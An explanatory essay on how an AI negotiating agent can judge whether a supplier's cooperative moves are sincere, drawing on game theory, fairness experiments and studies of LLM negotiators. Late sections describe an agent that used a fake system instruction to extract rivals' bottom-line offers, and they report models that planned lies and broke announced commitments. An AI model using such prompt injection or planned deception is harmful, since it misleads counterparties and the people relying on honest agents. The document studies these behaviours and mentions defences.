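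The friendly message is cheap talk, which means the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but can't lie. A stock record that the buyer can check would be verifiable disclosure.

Cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides' interests are close enough. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium a sender reports only the range in which its private information lies. For illustration, suppose the supplier knows how many spare parts the buyer will need, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The buyer wants to order exactly that number, while the supplier wants it to order 10 more. The supplier can credibly tell the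 buyer only whether the number is below or above 30, and the buyer then orders 15 or 65, the middle of each range. The cutoff is 30 because at that number the supplier would like an order of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the supplier wanted the buyer to order 25 or more extra parts, the buyer couldn't believe any message.

According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but reveals nothing useful in a zero-sum game. A supplier's message that it values the partnership is close to the zero-sum case, because sincere and exploitative suppliers both want the buyer to believe it.

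### How sure the agent has to be

Let p be the probability that the supplier is sincere, g the buyer's gain from sharing the schedule with a sincere supplier, and l its loss from sharing it with an exploiter. Sharing brings pg − (1 − p)l on average, and refusing brings 0. The agent should therefore share the schedule if

p > l / (g + l).

Here g is 1 and l is 2, in thousands of dollars, so p has to be above 2/3, or about 0.67. The agent can update p with Bayes' rule in the form

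new odds = old odds × P(move | sincere) / P(move | exploiter).

The table shows how this works if the agent starts with even odds. The costly concession could be an offer to pay $1,500 for a tool that only this buyer's parts require. The percentages are illustrative.

| What the supplier's agent does | Sincere suppliers that do this | Exploiters that do this | Probability of sincerity afterwards | Average result of sharing |
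|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a polite message | 95% | 95% | 0.50 | −$500 |
| Makes the costly concession | 60% | 20% | 0.75 | +$250 |
| Doesn't make the costly concession | 40% | 80% | 0.33 | −$1,000 |

The polite message is not evidence of sincerity, because both types are equally likely to send it. The costly concession is three times as likely to come from a sincere supplier, which is enough to justify sharing. But if exploiters learn that the concession works and more than 30% of them start making it, it no longer justifies sharing. Even if exploiters don't adapt, the concession leaves p below the required 0.67 in a market where fewer than 40% of suppliers are sincere.

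The rule changes slightly when the offer may be an accident. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 45% chance that the 2% discount is sincere, a 15% chance that it is bait, and a 40% chance that it is a pricing error by a supplier that would do nothing with the schedule. Sharing the schedule then brings 0.45 × $1,000 − 0.15 × $2,000, or $150 on average, even though the probability of sincerity is well below 0.67. A pricing error adds no gain or loss, so the agent should leave it out and compare only the other two possibilities. Sincerity makes up three quarters of the remaining 60%, which is above the 0.67 that the rule requires.

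A trained habit is harder to classify. The same training that makes a model concede may also keep it from misusing the schedule. But the company that runs the model can also read the schedule, and it may not share the model's habits.

### When intention matters and when only the terms do

An agent needs to know the other side's intentions only if they help it predict later moves that affect its user. In a single purchase with an enforceable contract for the price, delivery date and quality, the buyer's agent can compare the terms with its best alternative. A 2% discount saves the buyer $400 whatever the seller's reason, so the agent can accept it and still refuse to share the schedule.

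The supplier's intention matters for whatever the contract leaves open, such as how it uses the schedule, whom it serves first in a shortage, and whether it offers the discount again next year. The buyer's agent can sometimes avoid having to judge intention by adding terms to the contract. If a cap on prices in the busiest weeks reduces the possible loss from $2,000 to $500, the probability of sincerity that the agent needs before sharing the schedule falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Its starting estimate of 0.5 is then high enough for it to share the schedule without further evidence.

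### Cost, repetition and response

The buyer's agent can look at what the supplier gives up by making the move, whether the supplier repeats it, and whether the move depends on what the agent does.

| Explanation | Cost to the supplier | Repetition | Response to the buyer's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere cooperation | can be high | continues | yes |
| Accident | any | rare | no |
| Trained habit | usually low | continues | little or none |
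| Bait | below the expected gain | stops once it has worked | yes |

The cost of a concession helps distinguish sincere cooperation from bait. Suppose a sincere supplier expects 12 monthly orders with a profit of $300 each, so the buyer's trust is worth $3,600 to it. An exploiter expects to gain $2,000 once. A concession that costs between $2,000 and $3,600 is worthwhile only for the sincere supplier. The discount costs $400, so both can afford it. The $1,500 tool also costs less than the exploiter hopes to gain, but it leaves the exploiter little expected profit if the buyer might still refuse to share.

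To judge how much the other side is giving up, the agent has to know what that side wants, and language models often don't. In *Mind or Message*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations between models over five issues, including one on which both sides wanted the same outcome. Afterwards, the negotiators recognised the shared interest in only 37% of cases, and 77% of the deals missed the outcome that was best for both. A supplier's agent may offer early delivery as a favour when the supplier just wants to empty its warehouse, and a buyer's agent that doesn't notice this might make a real concession in return.

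Repeated cooperative moves are less likely to be accidents. Suppose the supplier's agent either always or never intends to cooperate, the buyer's agent is 90% sure it never does, and one move in eight comes out as the opposite of what the supplier's agent intended. After one cooperative move, the probability that it was an accident is 56%. After two in a row, the probability that both were accidents is 16%, and after three it is 3%. But repetition does little to rule out a habit or bait, since a model that always splits the difference will keep doing so, and a patient deceiver will continue until the buyer trusts it.

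The buyer's agent can test for a habit by varying its own behaviour, for example by holding firm in one round and conceding in the next. Suppose a responsive supplier's agent concedes 80% of the time after a concession and 20% of the time after a refusal, while a habitual one concedes half the time in either case. Each reply that fits the responsive pattern multiplies the odds that the supplier's agent is responsive by 1.6, so five such replies raise those odds about tenfold. The DoM(2) receiver never got this kind of evidence from the threshold sender because it didn't test its belief by rejecting offers.

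The hardest case is bait that is repeated and responsive. The buyer's agent could share one month of the schedule first. This catches an impatient exploiter while exposing only that month, but a patient one behaves well until it has the whole year. If more than half of exploiters are patient, a successful trial month doesn't raise p from 0.50 to the required 0.67. Anomaly detection also misses patient exploiters, because they behave normally until then.

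### How people respond to intentions

AI agents also negotiate with people, who often care about the intention behind an offer even when that intention doesn't affect their payoff. *When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) compared ultimatum offers from people with offers from a random device, and found that people were more willing to accept a low offer from the device.

*Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) points out two problems with this experiment. Participants who faced a human proposer had to decide in both roles before learning which one they had, while those who faced the random device did not. In one version, the experimenters also made the offers themselves but let participants believe that other people had made them.

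Falk and colleagues avoided both problems in an experiment with 112 students in Zurich. Two players start with 12 points each. The first can give the second up to 6 points, which the experimenter triples, or take up to 6. The second can then reward the first or spend points to punish, and each point spent on punishment removes 3 points from the first player. The first player chose the move in one group, while in the other the experimenter chose it by rolling dice in front of the second player, with probabilities that matched people's choices in an earlier study. The table shows how much the second player's reply changed the first player's points on average.

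| First move | Chosen by the first player | Chosen by dice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 6 points | +6.55 | +1.39 |
| Takes 6 points | −8.09 | −1.43 |

Thirty percent of those who faced a move decided by dice never rewarded or punished anyone, while nobody who faced a deliberate move was entirely selfish. But some people did reward or punish moves decided by dice, so the outcome itself also matters to them.

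People also judge an offer by what the other side could have offered instead. In a related experiment that Falk and colleagues describe, responders rejected a split of 8 to 2 in 44% of cases when the proposer could have chosen 5 to 5, but in only 9% of cases when the alternative was 10 to 0. An agent can use the same comparison as evidence. A 2% discount shows little goodwill if the supplier's costs have just fallen by 10%, and much more if the supplier was already selling close to cost.

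In repeated games, players can also earn more money by considering each other's intentions. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each move had a one-in-eight chance of turning into its opposite. The game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after each round. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 8. Some players saw only the partner's actual move, while others also saw the intended one. The table shows how often players cooperated in the later games of each session.

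| Benefit to the partner | Only the actual move visible | Intended move also visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When players could see their partners' intended moves, cooperation rose to about the level of a game without errors. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, 82% of players' next decisions matched the intended move. Players who couldn't see intentions more often used strategies based on several past rounds, perhaps to work out which defections were accidents.

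There were two exceptions. With the smaller benefit, about 15% of players punished accidental defections as if they were deliberate. With the larger benefit, about 19% forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident. Rand and colleagues suggest that when cooperation is valuable, it makes sense to show a willingness to cooperate even if the partner's cooperation was accidental. Similarly, a buyer's agent could answer a mistaken discount with a small favour and see whether deliberate cooperation follows.

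### How often to forgive

Noise can also make a cooperative partner appear to defect. A supplier's agent may misread a date, or a message may arrive late. Tit-for-tat handles this badly. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each per round until one defects by accident. They then take turns retaliating and average 2.5, until another accident either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. In a long game, they average only 2.25 even if errors are rare.

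Generous tit-for-tat also cooperates after the partner cooperates, but it forgives a defection with probability q. The more it forgives, the sooner a misunderstanding ends. If it forgives too much, however, the partner can profit by defecting on purpose. A single deliberate defection brings the partner 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round, the partner cooperates again but meets retaliation with probability 1 − q, which reduces its payoff from 3 to 0. Defecting doesn't pay if

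3(1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1/3.

A partner that always defects earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is below 3 when q is below 1/2, so the first condition is stricter. The best forgiveness rate is therefore 1/3, the highest rate that gives the partner no reason to defect. The agent should choose at random which defections to forgive, because a partner that knew which rounds would be forgiven would defect in exactly those rounds.

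The next table compares the two strategies in a long game with an error rate of 5%.

| Partner | Tit-for-tat earns | Generous tit-for-tat earns |
|---|---|---|
| A player with the same strategy | 2.25 | 2.86 |
| A player that always tries to defect | 1.10 | 0.80 |

An agent that is generous gains 0.61 points per round with a cooperative partner and loses 0.30 with an exploiter. If cooperative partners use the same strategy as the agent, generosity raises the agent's average score unless more than about two thirds of partners are exploiters.

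The rate of 1/3 applies only to these payoffs and to long games with rare errors. In the experiment by Rand and colleagues, the same reasoning gives

q ≤ 1 − c / [bδ(1 − 2E)],

where c is the cost of cooperating, b the benefit to the partner, δ the chance of another round and E the error rate. With a benefit of 8, a player can forgive up to 62% of defections. With a benefit of 3, the limit is slightly below zero, so even strict tit-for-tat can't make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner. This agrees with their finding that constant defection is the only equilibrium in that game when players can't see intentions. A developer should therefore set the forgiveness rate from the value of the relationship and the number of honest mistakes to expect.

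### Warmth in the MIT negotiation competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of friendliness between AI agents so far. The researchers invited 278 people from over 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations, mostly over a rental contract, a job contract or the price of a chair. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness).

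Overall, warm agents earned more for themselves, created more joint value in the rental and job negotiations, and left a better impression on their counterparties. They did better because they reached more deals. But in the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents got more out of completed deals, but their negotiations failed more often.

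Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90% of the time and earns 50 points from each, while a cold agent reaches a deal 70% of the time and earns 60. The warm agent averages 45 points and the cold one 42. If each could get 30 points from another partner after a failed negotiation, the warm agent would average 48 and the cold one 51. The benefit of warmth therefore probably depends on how much an agent loses when a negotiation fails.

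The participants chose how warm to make their agents, so the competition can't show that warmth caused the better results. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written instructions that were better in other ways, and the main analysis controlled only for dominance.

The results also don't mean that an agent should trust a warm counterparty. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, whose prompt told it to build rapport like a therapist and then use everything it learned to get as much value as possible. It was good at reaching deals and claiming value. Another agent, Inject+Voss, sent a fake system instruction that asked the other agent to list its offers, including its best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. This deceived other agents, and Inject+Voss did very well. A simple filter that prevents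 an agent from revealing its limits would stop this trick without modeling the counterparty's intentions.

Tone can also affect how a language model interprets the same offers. Li and colleagues rewrote one side's messages in an assertive or an accommodating style without changing the offers. Models identified that side's top priority 52.5% of the time after reading the assertive version and 47.2% after the accommodating one. The model's own preferences had a larger effect. A model that hadn't taken part in the negotiation was right 67% of the time when it was given the same preferences as the side it was judging, and 52% when it was given the reverse. If delivery dates matter to a buyer, its agent may therefore assume that they matter to the supplier too, and interpret a concession on delivery as a sacrifice. The developer could reduce both problems by having a separate model judge the offers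 without seeing the messages or the buyer's preferences.

### What language models announce and what they do

The buyer's agent can't rely on asking the supplier's agent how it would use the schedule, because models don't reliably do what they announce. In an experiment with people, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let participants announce their next move in a repeated game with errors. Most messages were honest, though most participants lied at least occasionally. Announcements increased cooperation when the returns from cooperating were high and reduced it when they were low. Arechar and colleagues conclude that cheap talk helps only when people already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

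Recent studies find that announcements by language models are less dependable. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three leading models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted, so the researchers could distinguish a planned lie from a change of mind. In the settings with the most deception, over 90% of the broken announcements were planned. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another, so a developer can't rely on a general honesty score. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also finds that leading models readily break public promises when it benefits them.

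However, an agent can break a promise without having lied. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from games in which models exchanged messages and then chose whether to cooperate or defect. In one, Claude proposed that both sides cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, so it seems to have misunderstood the options. In others, Gemini and GPT-5.5 said they wanted to cooperate and then did. These exchanges were selected, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs. But they suggest that an agent should ask for specific commitments, such as a price for a given week, because two models may understand "cooperation" differently.

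Models may also interpret announcements differently. Shi and colleagues found that some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A model that treats announcements as binding is probably at a disadvantage when its partner doesn't.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several things that can make cheap talk credible, including a reliable record, reputation and repeated dealings. An AI agent's record is useful only as long as its model and instructions stay the same. If the supplier switches to another model, or rewrites its prompt to focus on profit, ten months of honesty may be a poor guide to how its agent will behave in the eleventh. The buyer's agent could ask the supplier to disclose such changes and lower its trust after each one.

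An agent may also negotiate with a copy of itself. Two copies are more likely to agree on what an announcement means, but this doesn't make them trustworthy, since the same model can be honest in one game and deceptive in another. A copy may still be easier to predict. Suppose two copies play a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and make the same choice with probability s. An agent that cooperates earns 3s on average, and one that defects earns s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s. Cooperators therefore do better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

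Decision theorists disagree about whether two copies of a model should cooperate because they are likely to choose alike, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. The buyer's and supplier's agents also have different instructions and different things to gain, so s, the probability that they make the same choice, may be much lower than the shared model would suggest. A developer can estimate s by giving one copy the buyer's instructions and another the supplier's, then counting how often their choices match over repeated trials.
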